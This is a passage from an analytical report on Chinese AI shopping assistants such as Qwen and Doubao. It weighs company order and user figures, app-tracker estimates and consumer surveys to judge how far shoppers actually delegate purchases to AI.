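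Nearly 200 million orders from 140 million people is about 1.4 orders each. If each person placed at least one order and the holiday total covers all their orders, then 140 million were first orders and at most 60 million were repeats. At most 60 million people placed those repeat orders, so at least 80 million ordered exactly once.

The two periods do not match exactly, since people could order through Qwen from mid-January and the count of shoppers ran to the end of February, so the true split could be somewhat better or worse. But it is hard to conclude from these totals that people were routinely buying things through Qwen by the end of February. Most shoppers seem to have tried it once or twice while the drinks were free.

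The same filing reports a larger figure of 300 million monthly active users in February. This includes every kind of use and all consumer versions of Qwen "across all platforms", not only the app. Press reports often put the 300 million next to Taobao's catalogue of four billion products, so readers can easily mistake it for the number of shoppers.

Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that 250 million people had tried AI shopping by August. This is a running total since the app's launch, so it can only rise. It includes, for example, a student who claimed one free tea in February, then deleted the app and went back to ordering through Taobao.

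The difference between the two totals is 110 million people who tried AI shopping for the first time after February. *双十一，谁能靠AI获得大结果？* (2026), a column by 象先志 on the site DoNews, describes these 110 million as users whom Qwen had retained. That is a misreading, because subtracting one running total from another counts all the new users, whether or not they stayed. A few lines later, the column correctly says that only purchase frequency and repeat orders could show whether people kept buying through Qwen.

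The number of new users is still large for a function that was only seven months old in August. Another 110 million people tried the service after the New Year campaign ended, at a rate of well under a million a day, compared with perhaps six million a day in February. The Next Web puts the number of online shoppers in China at roughly 975 million, so about a quarter of them had tried buying through Qwen at least once by August.

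It is also well below The Economist's figure of 600 million users of agentic apps. Other companies' users could account for some of the difference, but many people use more than one assistant, so adding the companies' totals would count some people more than once.

Alibaba reported again on 19 November, with less data on shopping. Inside Retail's *Why is Alibaba making more profit from its shopping business?* still used the August figure of 250 million. 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, reported that the Qwen app now offered help in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel, work and study. That count doesn't measure how much people use the app.

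Alibaba Group (2026) said in its November release that better AI on its shopping platforms had brought a "notable increase" in general-knowledge questions. These questions could lead to sales, since someone who asks which fabrics stay warm when wet may well be about to buy a jacket, but people may also just enjoy asking them. Alibaba gave no figure for the increase, and in August it had described only "rapid growth" in the use of Qwen inside the Taobao app. It did report a loss of 10.5 billion yuan at the division that includes the Qwen app. Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) links that loss partly to the cost of running the assistant.

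### Advice at JD.com, hotels at ByteDance and a test at Tencent

JD.com's main figure counts people who sought shopping advice from its AI assistant, Dongdong. The assistant drew nearly 80 million users during the 2026 Singles' Day sale, more than three times as many as in 2025, according to The Straits Times. JD.com did not say how many of them bought the products they asked about. An earlier JD.com assistant, Jingyan, attracted just over 50 million users between its launch in 2023 and May 2026. The two counts may not be comparable, but interest in asking AI about products seems to be growing quickly.

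Douyin's local-services business, part of ByteDance, reported that hotel orders through Doubao rose by more than 56% over the Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays, compared with the period before. The company gave no starting number, so the rise could be from 1,000 orders to 1,560 or from a million to 1.56 million. The timing also inflates the increase, because people book more hotels around a long holiday whether or not they use an AI. Comparing the increase with that for all hotel orders on Douyin would remove most of this effect.

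Tencent's newest figure for everyday tasks is Xiaowei's 30 million daily users. Daily use is a more demanding measure than a running total because it excludes people who have stopped using Xiaowei. But Tencent controls how many people can join the test and has been steadily admitting more, so the count can rise even if each person uses Xiaowei less. Without the number admitted, it is impossible to tell whether 30 million is most of them or a small minority. There is also no count of how many users ordered anything.

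The company also drew attention to WorkBuddy, its agent for office work. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people use WorkBuddy daily and consume over 100 trillion tokens a day, making it China's most used AI product by tokens. That is around 10 million tokens per user per day, enough to order about 140 coffees at the 70,000 tokens 懒人 used for one. A long piece of office work uses far more tokens than an errand, so a ranking by tokens is almost bound to favour WorkBuddy over a shopping assistant, however many people use each.

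The companies' figures differ in how much delegation they imply. Several could include people who handed over nothing at all.

| Figure | What the company counted | Lowest level of delegation it could include |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million in nine hours, 6 February | Orders through Qwen | 4 |
| 120 million in a week of February | AI purchases paid for through Alipay | 4 |
| Nearly 200 million over the New Year holiday | Orders that Qwen "facilitated" | 3 |
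| 300 million in February | Monthly users of Qwen on all platforms | 1 |
| 140 million by the end of February, 250 million by August | People who had ever tried AI shopping in the Qwen app | 2, if Alibaba counts advice as an "experience" |
| More than 56% over the autumn holidays | Growth in hotel orders through Doubao | 3 |
| Nearly 80 million for Singles' Day | People who asked Dongdong for advice | 2 |
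| 30 million in November | Daily users of Xiaowei during its test | 1 |

The only rows that clearly require level 4 date from February, when Alibaba was giving out coupons for free drinks. That does not mean people stopped ordering afterwards. Alibaba may have chosen to report a growing number of people instead of a falling number of orders. But if orders had kept rising after the coupons ran out, Alibaba would have had good reason to announce it.

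### What the companies leave out

The most important missing figure is how many of the 140 million people who had tried AI shopping by the end of February bought something through Qwen in May. Alibaba could calculate this measure of repeat purchases from its own records, and it would be more informative than any total the company has released. QuestMobile's figures for the whole app, which the DoNews column quotes, show that daily users rose about tenfold during the campaign and then fell by more than half from that peak by 23 February. These figures cover every use of Qwen, so they cannot show whether the people who stayed were shopping or using it for other tasks, such as getting help with essays.

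The companies also do not separate subsidised orders from the rest. The distinction matters most for Alibaba, but ByteDance also offered coupons through Doubao for Singles' Day, so its autumn order counts will have the same problem. If people use an assistant only when it is cheaper than the ordinary app, they are using it for the discount. The discounts might still create a habit, as Alibaba hopes, and the test would be whether customers still order drinks through the assistant when they have no coupon.

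Cancellations are a smaller gap in these figures. An order can fail at payment, reach a shop that cannot make it, or end in a refund. Alipay's figure covers completed payments, so it should exclude orders that failed at payment. Alibaba's figure of 10 million covers orders placed, on a day when the app was failing and drivers were queuing outside tea shops, so noticeably fewer drinks may have arrived. Cancellations would also be a rough measure of how often an assistant bought the wrong thing.

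The companies do not publish the share of their orders that comes through AI. Taobao and its delivery service handle so many orders that the significance of 200 million in a few weeks can't be judged without their totals for the same period. Inside Retail noted in November that Alibaba had still not disclosed sales figures for AI shopping or the proportion of its users who go on to buy.

The companies probably have the missing data. In the same results, Alibaba reported that paid orders on Xianyu, its second-hand marketplace, had grown 29%, so it is willing to publish order growth when it suits. ByteDance has added a Doubao section to its seller software that shows each seller how much business the assistant brings in, and it could add these figures up.

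Even the AI share would not show how much new business an assistant brought in. As the DoNews column points out, when someone who would have bought a voucher on Douyin buys it through Doubao instead, Doubao's sales go up but the seller gains nothing. An AI share of 10% could be new business or purchases that customers would have made anyway. To tell which, a company would have to compare the total spending of similar groups of customers with and without the assistant.

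## What independent measurements of app use and sales show

Independent research firms can fill some of these gaps by estimating how many people open Qwen or Doubao and how often they return, but they know much less about what people buy there. Their estimates sometimes differ by a factor of two, and the largest figures are for categories too broad to be much use for measuring ordering.

### How research firms count users

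No firm can observe every phone in China, so each one measures a sample and scales up the results. WiseApp's *Data Collection Method* explains how the South Korean firm collects anonymous app data from more than 80,000 people who have agreed to take part, then adjusts the results to match the country's smartphone users. If students made up 10% of smartphone users but 20% of the panel, each student's data would count half as much.

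The Chinese firm Analysys uses a wider mix of data. According to Datarade's *Analysys Qianfan*, it collects Android data through code inside 30,000 apps and gets iPhone data from China's three big telecoms carriers. Analysys weights its sample by age, gender, region and type of phone, and adjusts it every quarter as manufacturers ship new models.

Analysts mostly quote QuestMobile. QuestMobile's *Company Profile* does not explain the firm's method. It lists Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as clients, so QuestMobile is ranking its own customers. These companies can compare its estimates with their own records, which should discourage large errors, but QuestMobile also has a reason not to offend them.

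Sampling error makes small changes in estimated user numbers hard to interpret. China had 1.281 billion mobile internet users in September 2026, according to IT之家 (2026). If 33% of a weighted sample opened Doubao that month, a firm would estimate about 423 million users. An error of one percentage point would change that estimate by about 13 million.

### Who counts as a user of an AI assistant

QuestMobile's largest figure is 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September, or nine in ten of China's mobile internet users. It is that high only because it includes assistants that people never chose to install. According to 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, phone makers' assistants make up 48.9% of the category, and AI-native apps, whose main function is an AI assistant, make up 42.7%. The rest presumably comes from AI inside older apps and on websites.

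Some phone features make suggestions without a request. OPPO's suggestion feature, which had 115 million monthly users in September, predicts what someone might want based on their situation and offers it. QuestMobile calls this "unconscious triggering". The feature may well be useful, but someone who only glances at a suggestion has not delegated a task.

QuestMobile also publishes narrower categories. They overlap, so adding them up would count many people several times.

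| Category | Monthly users, September 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| General AI assistants of all kinds | 1,157 million | +44% |
| Phone makers' AI | 783 million | +16.9% |
| AI features inside other apps | 639 million | −15.6% |
| AI-native apps | 546 million | +82.1% |
| AI "life assistants" | 347 million | +55% |

The last category sounds closest to the delegation of everyday tasks, but 杨's account of the report does not formally define it. It describes life assistants only as moving towards "service delivery", meaning that they increasingly do things for the user as well as give information. It sets no minimum for counting someone as a user, such as one completed order. Someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant and then books it by telephone might count, so 347 million is not an estimate of how many people order through AI.

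The count of AI-native apps is easier to interpret. CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* explains that it covers separate mobile apps built around a large AI model, and that QuestMobile removes duplicates from the total. The ranking leaves out assistants preinstalled by phone makers, according to a note reported in 快科技's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行*. It also excludes AI features inside other apps, so a person who uses Qwen only through Taobao should not count as a user of the Qwen app.

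The Economist put the number of users of agentic apps at more than 600 million. QuestMobile counted 440 million monthly users of AI-native apps in March and 499 million in June, including people who only asked questions. The Economist's figure therefore probably includes people who used AI built into older apps or phones, or who had tried an assistant once and stopped.

### Doubao grows while Qwen stays level

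Doubao accounts for most of the growth in AI-native apps since the spring. QuestMobile's estimates of monthly users, in millions, were:

| | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-native apps | 440 | 499 | 546 |
| Doubao | 345 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen | 166 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | 130 | 123 |

The three apps' September figures add up to 700 million, well above the whole category's total of 546 million, so many people must use more than one. For example, someone may ask DeepSeek about a contract and order lunch through Qwen.

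Qwen gained 126 million monthly users between January and March, according to 世界新聞網's *月活暴漲40倍 阿里千問APP用戶增長最多* (2026), which implies it had about 40 million in January. Its user count has been roughly flat since March. The fall of 9 million between June and September is smaller than the effect of a one-point sampling error, so it is weak evidence of a decline. But there is no sign of growth either, even though Alibaba connected Qwen to the whole of Taobao in May.

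Older apps remain much bigger. Taobao had 983 million monthly users in June, nearly six times as many as Alibaba's assistant app, Qwen, and Doubao ranked only 16th among all Chinese apps, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). Most Taobao users therefore didn't open Qwen that month.

*AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that another firm, Xsignal, put Doubao at 528 million monthly users in June, 38% above QuestMobile's estimate. Xsignal includes people who use Doubao's website, which explains some of the gap. It estimated that Qwen went from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million. The February figure is higher than the 300 million that Alibaba reported for all consumer versions of Qwen, so Xsignal's estimates may be somewhat high.

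Xsignal's later figures show Qwen passing 200 million monthly users again in June, then falling 14.55% to 177 million in July (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App月报*). Both firms' figures still show Doubao far ahead and no lasting growth for Qwen since the spring.

### Qwen's daily users after the free tea

Daily figures are a better guide to habit than monthly ones. According to QuestMobile estimates reported in the DoNews column, Qwen had 7.066 million daily users before Alibaba's Lunar New Year campaign, 73.52 million at the peak and 32.453 million on 23 February.

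32.453 ÷ 73.52 = 44% of the peak

32.453 ÷ 7.066 = 4.6 times the starting level

On 23 February, Qwen still had 25 million more daily users than before the campaign. That is a good result for a promotion, but it was too early to judge whether people had formed a habit. The nine-day holiday ended that day, and people could still redeem their coupons for another five days.

AICPB, which also tracks Chinese chatbots, recorded a much smaller rise and a gentler fall for Qwen. It estimated that Qwen peaked at 30 million users on New Year's Eve and had 22 million on 21 February, according to The Business Times' *ByteDance’s AI chatbot Doubao wins China holiday battle with 100 million users*. Qwen kept 73% of its peak, the highest share of the three big assistants, which AICPB attributed to its focus on practical, everyday uses.

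Alibaba's average of 20 million orders a day in the campaign's first six days seems more consistent with QuestMobile's peak of 73.5 million daily users than with a peak of 30 million. On an average day, the minimum would be about one order for every four users with QuestMobile's peak, and two for every three with the lower one. The higher ratio is still possible, since the tea was free.

The trackers' figures differ even more for the period afterwards. QbitAI, a technology publication with its own research unit, publishes monthly averages, which the DoNews column also quotes.

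| Qwen's daily users | QuestMobile | AICPB | QbitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 7.1 million | Under 10 million | |
| Peak | 73.5 million | 30 million | |
| 21 February | | 22 million | |
| 23 February | 32.5 million | | |
| March average | | | Nearly 44 million |
| September average | | | Over 62 million |
| 30 September | 29 million | | |

QbitAI found that Qwen's daily use grew by about 40% between March and September, while QuestMobile found that it was slightly lower at the end of September than at the end of the holiday. QuestMobile's September figure covers a single day, which could have been unusual, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The two firms' figures for Doubao are close, at 181 million on 30 September (QuestMobile) and a monthly average of more than 200 million (QbitAI).

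It is therefore unclear whether daily use of Qwen has grown since the campaign. QuestMobile's flat daily figures are at least consistent with its flat monthly ones. Together, the two sets of figures imply that people open Qwen much less regularly than Doubao. If 30 September was typical, Qwen's average monthly user opened it on five or six days that month, and Doubao's on about 13.

#### Most new users leave within three days

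QbitAI also found that Qwen and Doubao each lost more than 70% of the new users they gained in September within three days. Qwen's three-day retention, the share of new users still using the app three days after installing it, was about 27.2%, down from 27.99% in March. Doubao's fell from 30.92% to about 28.6%.

An app can still grow if the people who stay use it often. Doubao's downloads fell by about 47% between August and September, but its average daily users rose by about 2%.

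Three days is also too short a period to judge a shopping assistant fairly, since someone who uses Qwen to order a takeaway every Friday may count as lost by Monday. But Qwen does slightly worse than Doubao, which was still adding its shopping functions during 2026. If shopping gave new users a strong reason to come back, one might expect Qwen to do better. These figures, too, cover every use of the app, though.

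### The share of purchases that come through AI

The best available estimate of AI's share of purchases comes from WPIC, a marketing and technology company. According to WPIC data reported in The Straits Times, AI chatbot links led to roughly 5% of purchases on Douyin in October 2026. The share was above 20% for purchases that buyers think over, such as supplements.

Supplements suit an AI assistant because buyers may have questions that a chatbot can answer before it offers a link, such as whether two products contain the same ingredient or whether the more expensive one is worth the money. Buyers have less to ask about a refill of washing powder. If AI drove 5% of all purchases, and 20% of the tenth that buyers think over first, it would drive only about 3.3% of the rest.

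A purchase through a chatbot link may also involve little delegation. The buyer may have asked for a recommendation, followed the link, read the reviews and paid in the usual way, which is level 2 on the five-level scale. WPIC's 5% is therefore better evidence that assistants influence what people buy than that people let assistants buy for them.

The 5% estimate could understate or overstate AI's influence. It would miss purchases by people who take a chatbot's advice and then search for the product by hand. It may also miss the influence of AI built into ordinary shopping pages. Xinhua's *Beyond China's shopping festival* (2026) notes that Taobao, Douyin and Pinduoduo all added such functions for Singles' Day. But the estimate also includes purchases that people would have made anyway, and Doubao's Singles' Day coupons may have raised it.

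Five percent is still a lot for the first year of shopping through Doubao. WPIC's chief executive, Jacob Cooke, expects AI's share to keep growing until it is comparable to livestreaming's. He may be right, but WPIC's figure covers one platform in one month, and there is no equivalent figure for Taobao.

### Why Singles' Day sales don't settle the question

The 2026 Singles' Day, a shopping festival that now lasts about five weeks, was the first with these assistants in wide use. The data firm Syntun estimates that sales between 7 October and 11 November rose 4.8% to 1.78 trillion yuan, after a 14.2% rise in 2025 (Reuters, *China's Singles Day sales rise 4.8pc to 1.78 trillion yuan*). Syntun uses public information on the platforms and its own models (ABC Color, *Las ventas del Día del Soltero en China crecen un 4,8 %*, 2026). Alibaba and JD.com no longer publish their total festival sales,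 so there is little to check the estimate against.

The sales total does not show that the assistants failed. Yana Lubnina, a commentator for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, contrasted the nearly 80 million users of JD.com's assistant with the slow growth in sales. She suggested that people had got used to asking AI for tips but did not always trust it enough to buy something as a result. Her explanation could be true, but the sales total is not evidence for it.

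Suppose a group of shoppers spent 1,000 yuan in 2025, all through ordinary search, and 1,048 yuan in 2026, including 200 through an AI assistant. AI's share of sales rose from zero to 19%, while total sales grew by 4.8%. Total sales would have grown by the same amount if nobody had used the assistant. An assistant can change how people buy without changing how much they spend, and total sales measure only how much they spend.

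An assistant that finds lower prices could reduce Syntun's sales total. If a shopper uses it to buy a rice cooker for 250 yuan instead of 300, Syntun's figure falls by 50 yuan even though the purchase has moved to AI. According to a summary of analysts' research on the financial site 中财网, AI price comparison and simpler discount rules have made prices more transparent.

The slowdown also has several ordinary explanations. China's retail sales rose only 1.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and a long property slump has left households feeling poorer, according to Head Topics' *China Singles Day sales growth stalls as cautious shoppers curb spending*. Shops now offer discounts all year. Government subsidies for replacing old appliances have also lost much of their effect. 中财网 reports growth of just 0.3% in appliances and similar goods. Appliances were the largest category in general online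 retail during the festival, at 15.9% of sales, so slow growth there affects the total.

The 2025 figure of 14.2% may be the more unusual of the two. Retailers had raised festival sales mainly by making the festival longer, so some of that growth may have come from extra days. Growth of 4.8% is not far from the normal rate for online shopping. Online sales of goods rose 3.8% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *双11卖了17764亿元，但最猛的增长不在商品* (陆, 2026).

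Festival sales through rapid delivery, the kind of service Qwen used for its milk tea, rose 33% to 89.1 billion yuan. They made up only 5% of all festival sales but about 27% of the increase. This growth can't simply be credited to AI, because Meituan led the market, ahead of Taobao, and Syntun's published figures don't separate orders placed through an assistant from the rest.

To show that AI had moved purchases from one channel to another, a firm would need to measure AI's share of sales of the same products in both years. WPIC estimated such a share, but there is no matching estimate for October 2025. ByteDance had barely begun to let Doubao handle tasks by then, so AI's share was probably small, and most of the 5% is likely to be new to the AI channel.

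### Is the fight over entry points nearly finished?

QuestMobile's autumn report, published on 3 November, concluded that the war over AI entry points was nearly over, according to 观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声* (2026). In QuestMobile's view, the winners are independent apps that can complete a task on their own and assistants in a phone's operating system that connect to real services. Companies have shifted from gaining users to getting each one to use the product more.

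The average user of Doubao, the leading app, used it less in September than in June. Opens per user fell 6.1%, from 76.7 a month to 72.0, and time per user fell 7.8%, from 143.7 minutes a month to 132.5. The number of users grew by almost 10%, so the total time people spent in the app rose by only about 1%.

A growing app often attracts people who use it less than its early enthusiasts, so average use can fall without anyone losing interest. QuestMobile favours a similar explanation for AI-native apps as a whole, where use per person also fell. It attributes the fall to agents becoming less popular and describes the result as an improvement in the mix of users, not a loss. This reading is generous, because if interest in agents did decline, that is bad for companies that expect agents to do people's shopping.

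DeepSeek, by contrast, lost users, but those who remained opened it 5.8% more often and spent 9.5% longer in it. QuestMobile classes it as an AI search engine, so an assistant evidently doesn't need to sell anything to be used heavily.

Time spent in an app is an awkward measure of errands because a good assistant should finish them quickly. Doubao's average use lasts less than two minutes, which is long enough to order a coffee or to ask how to boil an egg, so the average doesn't show whether people are delegating tasks. Still, AI apps take up a small part of people's day. Time spent on them in September was 978 million hours higher than a year earlier, while time spent on short-drama apps rose by 13.3 billion hours, according to 聯合新聞網's *超越豆包！紅果短劇用戶9月達4.3億* (2026).

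WeChat is the biggest reason to doubt that the contest is nearly over. QuestMobile's third-quarter report mentions Xiaowei but doesn't give its number of users. Tencent counted 30 million daily users in a limited test, about as many as QuestMobile estimates for the Qwen app. QuestMobile puts WeChat's monthly audience at 1.154 billion. If Tencent opened Xiaowei to all of them and one in six used it on a given day, Xiaowei would have about 192 million daily users, more than Doubao had at the end of September.

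## What surveys say people let the assistants do

App trackers can estimate how often people open Doubao, but not what they ask it to do. Surveys provide some of that information. Chinese surveys mostly find that people like AI to research products and work out discounts, but are more reluctant to let it choose or buy for them. The Economist's figure of more than 600 million users of agentic apps probably comes from official survey data.

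### Where the 600 million probably came from

The Economist gave no source for its figure. A close match appears in *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the latest twice-yearly report from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). CNNIC put the number of people using generative AI at 602 million in December 2025. Its report is dated February 2026, three months before The Economist's article.

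CNNIC surveys people aged six and over, and counts them as generative AI users if they have used a product or service in the past six months, even if only to ask DeepSeek one question. Its interviewers telephone randomly generated numbers across mainland China, and it weights the results to match the population. CNNIC gives a maximum sampling error of 0.64 percentage points for estimates such as the share of people online. For a population of 1.4 billion, that is about 9 million people either way, so the count itself is fairly reliable.

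CNNIC also asked what people used generative AI for. The numbers of people below come from multiplying each share by 602 million.

| Purpose | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 76.0% | 457 million |
| Making or editing images and video | 47.8% | 288 million |
| Writing or editing text | 37.6% | 226 million |
| Work summaries, minutes and slides | 32.5% | 196 million |
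| "Life assistant" | 30.6% | 184 million |
| Entertainment | 30.1% | 181 million |
| Writing or editing code | 10.8% | 65 million |

The shares add up to 265%, so the average user named between two and three purposes. There is no separate category for placing orders or using an agent. The closest is "life assistant", which CNNIC doesn't define and could cover planning a dinner as well as ordering one. If everyone who had ordered through an AI chose that category, at most 184 million people had ordered this way, and probably far fewer. The Qwen app began taking orders only in January 2026, after CNNIC's survey period had ended.

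The match with The Economist's figure suggests that the magazine used CNNIC's count, but doesn't prove it. The same CNNIC report counts 630 million users of online food delivery, which is also "more than 600 million", so the match could easily be a coincidence. The Economist may have had an estimate from a company or an analyst. But if it used CNNIC's count, it described everyone who had tried a chatbot as a user of an agentic app.

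By June 2026 CNNIC's count of generative AI users had passed 700 million, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). About 76% engage with AI "primarily" to ask questions. This is presumably a share of AI users, as it was in December, which makes it about 530 million people. The newspaper calls it a share of internet users, but 76% of China's 1.125 billion internet users would be 855 million people, far more than the number who use generative AI.

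The share of people asking questions therefore barely changed in the half-year when Alibaba gave away tea and connected Qwen to Taobao. Ordering could still have grown, since people who order things also ask questions. The newspaper's account of the June report gives no figure for orders or agents either, but it reports that use of AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year.

### Comparing prices and placing orders

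On 26 June 2026, Shanghai's consumer council published a report on the mid-year "618" sale, based on 4,308 questionnaires. More than 38% of consumers said AI pushed expensive products first, according to 澎湃新闻's *上海消保委调查：超38%消费者反馈AI优先推送高价商品* (2026). City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails* adds that 85% of respondents had tried using AI to choose products, but only 16% believed the recommendations accurately matched their needs.

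The council collected the answers through its own WeChat account. People who follow a consumer watchdog are probably warier than the average shopper, however many of them respond, and some may have followed it because a purchase went wrong.

The 38% figure is also based on impressions. Someone who asks for a good rice cooker and sees a 900-yuan model first may suspect the AI of favouring expensive goods when it was only responding to the request for quality. Controlled experiments are a better test of bias. The 16% figure is harder to dismiss, although a suggestion can be useful without being "accurately matched". The two figures at least show that many people use these tools without trusting them very much.

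Huxiu also reports separate figures, credited only to "a domestic survey", for different kinds of help. Between 65% and 70% of respondents accepted AI that organised information, compared prices or calculated discounts. Acceptance fell to between 37% and 48% for direct purchase advice or automatic ordering. Huxiu does not attribute these figures to the Shanghai council, which the same article cites for the 38%. It doesn't give the sample size or say who ran the survey, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

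Purchase advice is only level 2 on the five-level scale, but it falls in the less popular group along with automatic ordering, which is level 5. People seem to become cautious once the AI starts judging what they should buy, even before it can spend their money.

Huxiu's article offers a rough formula for when delegation is worthwhile:

Net benefit = better match + searching saved − effort of explaining preferences − effort of checking and correcting − allowance for risk

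A woman shopping for a winter jacket could reasonably let an AI compare jackets but not place the order, even if she thinks the AI is quite good. Having it compare twenty jackets might save her an hour, and a poor comparison does little harm because she will look at the jacket before she pays. If the AI also places the order, it saves her only a few more seconds and might order the wrong size.

Huxiu argues that shoppers are happier to let AI narrow down clothes, which they can easily return, than to let it choose electronics. By this reasoning, a product's price matters less than how easily the buyer can correct a mistake. A laptop should be easier for an AI to choose than a dress because its specifications are more standard, but a mistake is more expensive.

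National Business Daily surveyed more than 10,000 consumers before the same mid-year sale. Over 70% thought AI's greatest value lay in improving supply chains and making goods cheaper, while only 16% wanted it to handle tasks such as comparing prices and choosing products, City News Service reports. The survey's wording may explain much of the difference between this 16% and the high acceptance of price comparison described above. People asked to name AI's greatest value may well put lower prices first and still be glad of help with shopping. In the same survey, 48% said AI should save them time and effort without taking away the fun of shopping or their final say.

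### What shoppers asked AI to do for Singles' Day

China Youth Daily's survey centre and the polling site Wenjuan asked 1,000 people about the 2026 Singles' Day sale. Two-thirds (66.7%) said they used AI to help them shop, including 27.3% who said they involved it deeply, according to 世界新聞網's *今年雙11湊單 AI躍升年輕人購物「搭子」*. These were the tasks they preferred to give it:

| Task | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
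| Comparing prices, calculating discounts and combining coupons | 71.2% |
| Making shopping lists or buying guides | 47.6% |
| Recommending types of product, brands or items | 47.0% |
| Summarising reviews | 40.7% |
| Virtual try-on of clothes or make-up | 36.2% |
| Asking customer service about products or after-sales problems | 11.8% |

The list does not include placing an order. The last task is closest to what a personal agent such as Qwen Go does, because the AI deals with a business on the shopper's behalf. It was by far the least popular, but few people may have had access to an assistant that could do it, so its low popularity does not necessarily mean they disliked the idea.

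Chen Liying, a shopper under 30 from Guangdong, explained how she uses AI for the most popular task. She tells it what she wants to buy, which coupons she has and what their rules are, and asks for the cheapest combination. Then she checks the plan for mistakes on the shopping platform before paying, and places the order herself.

Some of this demand depends on how complicated the sales are. Asked why they used AI, 44.7% chose the complexity of the Singles' Day rules, while 54.8% wanted to save time and 53.5% feared paying too much or buying the wrong thing. If platforms keep simplifying their discounts, people will have less need for an AI to explain them. The 26.3% who were curious or following a trend may also stop using it.

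Most respondents (85.7%) thought AI would make shopping easier or cheaper, but only 18.4% expected it to help a great deal. A buyer in Zhengzhou who had asked AI to recommend a phone compared the AI to an online shop assistant and said the decision was still up to the buyer.

证券时报's *AI导购，要让消费者看得明明白白* (2026) cites a trade association for small and medium-sized businesses, which reported that nearly 80% of consumers actively consult AI when they shop. The newspaper gives no sample size or method. This figure, China Youth Daily's 67% and the Shanghai council's 85% all describe people who use AI to help them choose, not people who let it buy for them.

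### A survey of six countries

A survey for the payment company Checkout.com (2026) asked more directly about handing over purchases. In March, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 12,005 adults in Britain, the United States, Brazil, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. A third expected AI to drive at least 10% of their shopping within a year, while 24% said they would never let it do their shopping. On average, people said they would let an agent spend up to £177 on a single purchase without asking them.

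Checkout.com's announcement combines the six countries and gives no separate results for China. If each country supplied a sixth of the sample, the overall result of 33% could mean that 60% of Chinese respondents expected AI to drive a tenth of their shopping, with an average of about 28% elsewhere. It could also mean that only 10% of Chinese respondents did, with an average of about 38% elsewhere.

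Checkout.com also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells payment services to shops, names Alibaba among its customers, and uses the survey to argue that demand for AI shopping is ahead of the infrastructure for it. The answers could still be accurate, and the 24% who refuse don't help the company's case. But it has good reason to ask what people expect to do next year, because those answers are likely to sound more impressive than what people have already bought.

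The survey's comparison of products is more useful. Respondents were most willing to let AI handle groceries (41%) and household supplies (31%), and much less willing to let it handle financial services (15%). This fits Huxiu's argument about the consequences of mistakes. If Chinese shoppers feel the same way, they would be more willing to delegate the short, cheap errands that Chinese assistants started with.

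Huxiu reports on a survey of 3,054 American adults in which 88% had used a chat assistant to assess products, but only 10% of eventual buyers had completed the purchase inside the AI. Most respondents could not have used anything like Qwen's link with Taobao, so these figures cannot fill the gap.

### Older users and small towns

In CNNIC's December count, 26.4% of generative AI users, about 159 million people, were under 20, and students were the largest occupational group. Many of these users are schoolchildren, who may rely on AI for homework but are unlikely to use it to do the household's shopping. This is another reason to doubt that 600 million people were delegating errands.

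CNNIC found that 30.9 million internet users aged 60 or over had used AI, 9.4 million more than six months earlier. They made up only about 18% of internet users in that age group.

Older people could gain the most from an assistant. CNNIC suggests that AI that understands speech and images can help older and disabled people who struggle with ordinary apps. A man who can't find the sugar setting in a coffee app, for example, may have no trouble saying "less sugar". But he would still need a working payment account and a way to notice if the order was wrong. Only about 70% of all internet users told CNNIC they had at least a basic ability to link a bank card to an app and pay with it. CNNIC does not report how many older people have ordered anything through an assistant.

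There is even less evidence from small towns and villages. CNNIC does not separate urban from rural AI users. China Youth Daily's 1,000 respondents included only 46 from county towns and 17 from villages. Rural residents make up 27.9% of China's internet users, so a representative sample would have included about 279. The survey's findings therefore mainly describe shoppers in cities, especially large ones.

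The consultancy Accenture Song also included smaller and poorer cities, surveying 5,000 people aged 18 to 65 in cities from the first to the fifth tier, an informal ranking by size and wealth. It found that 77% used AI tools, according to Yicai Global's *China's Consumer Market Is Reshaped by AI Use, Rational Spending, Health Priority*. CNNIC's figure for the whole population in December was 42.8%. Accenture Song's sample left out children, people over 65 and rural residents, which probably explains much of the difference.

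### Willingness and habit

A survey can misjudge how much people delegate when some of them use an assistant only once, for a promotion. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver, normally uses Doubao, but he ordered a free milk tea through Qwen during the Lunar New Year campaign. "After that, I didn't use it again," he told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026).

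A survey that asked whether people had ever ordered through an AI would count Li as a yes, without showing that he did it only once, for a free drink. Alibaba's February totals suggest that tens of millions of others had also ordered just once by then.

Surveys can also make people look more cautious than they are. Someone who rejects "automatic ordering" may be imagining an AI that spends her money without asking (level 5). She might be happy to press "confirm" on a lunch order that Qwen has prepared (level 4). Most current products ask for confirmation like this, so answers about automatic ordering are weak evidence of whether people will use them.

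None of these Chinese surveys reports whether people would still use an assistant without a discount.

George Chen, a technology analyst at the Asia Group, told NPR that the New Year giveaways reminded him of the contest between Alibaba and Tencent over payment apps a decade earlier. He thought the earlier spending had given Chinese e-commerce a big boost. CNNIC now counts more than a billion users of online payment, so something companies once paid people to try can become a habit. But a payment app saves people from carrying cash every time they buy something, whereas Li already had an assistant he liked and other ways to order tea.

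## What tests show about errors and biased choices

Shoppers who won't let an assistant choose or buy for them have some reason to be cautious. Assistants can usually prepare an order for one named drink from one named shop, but they fail far more often on longer tasks and vague requests. Even a correct order can reflect a bias that the shopper can't see.

### Reporters' trials

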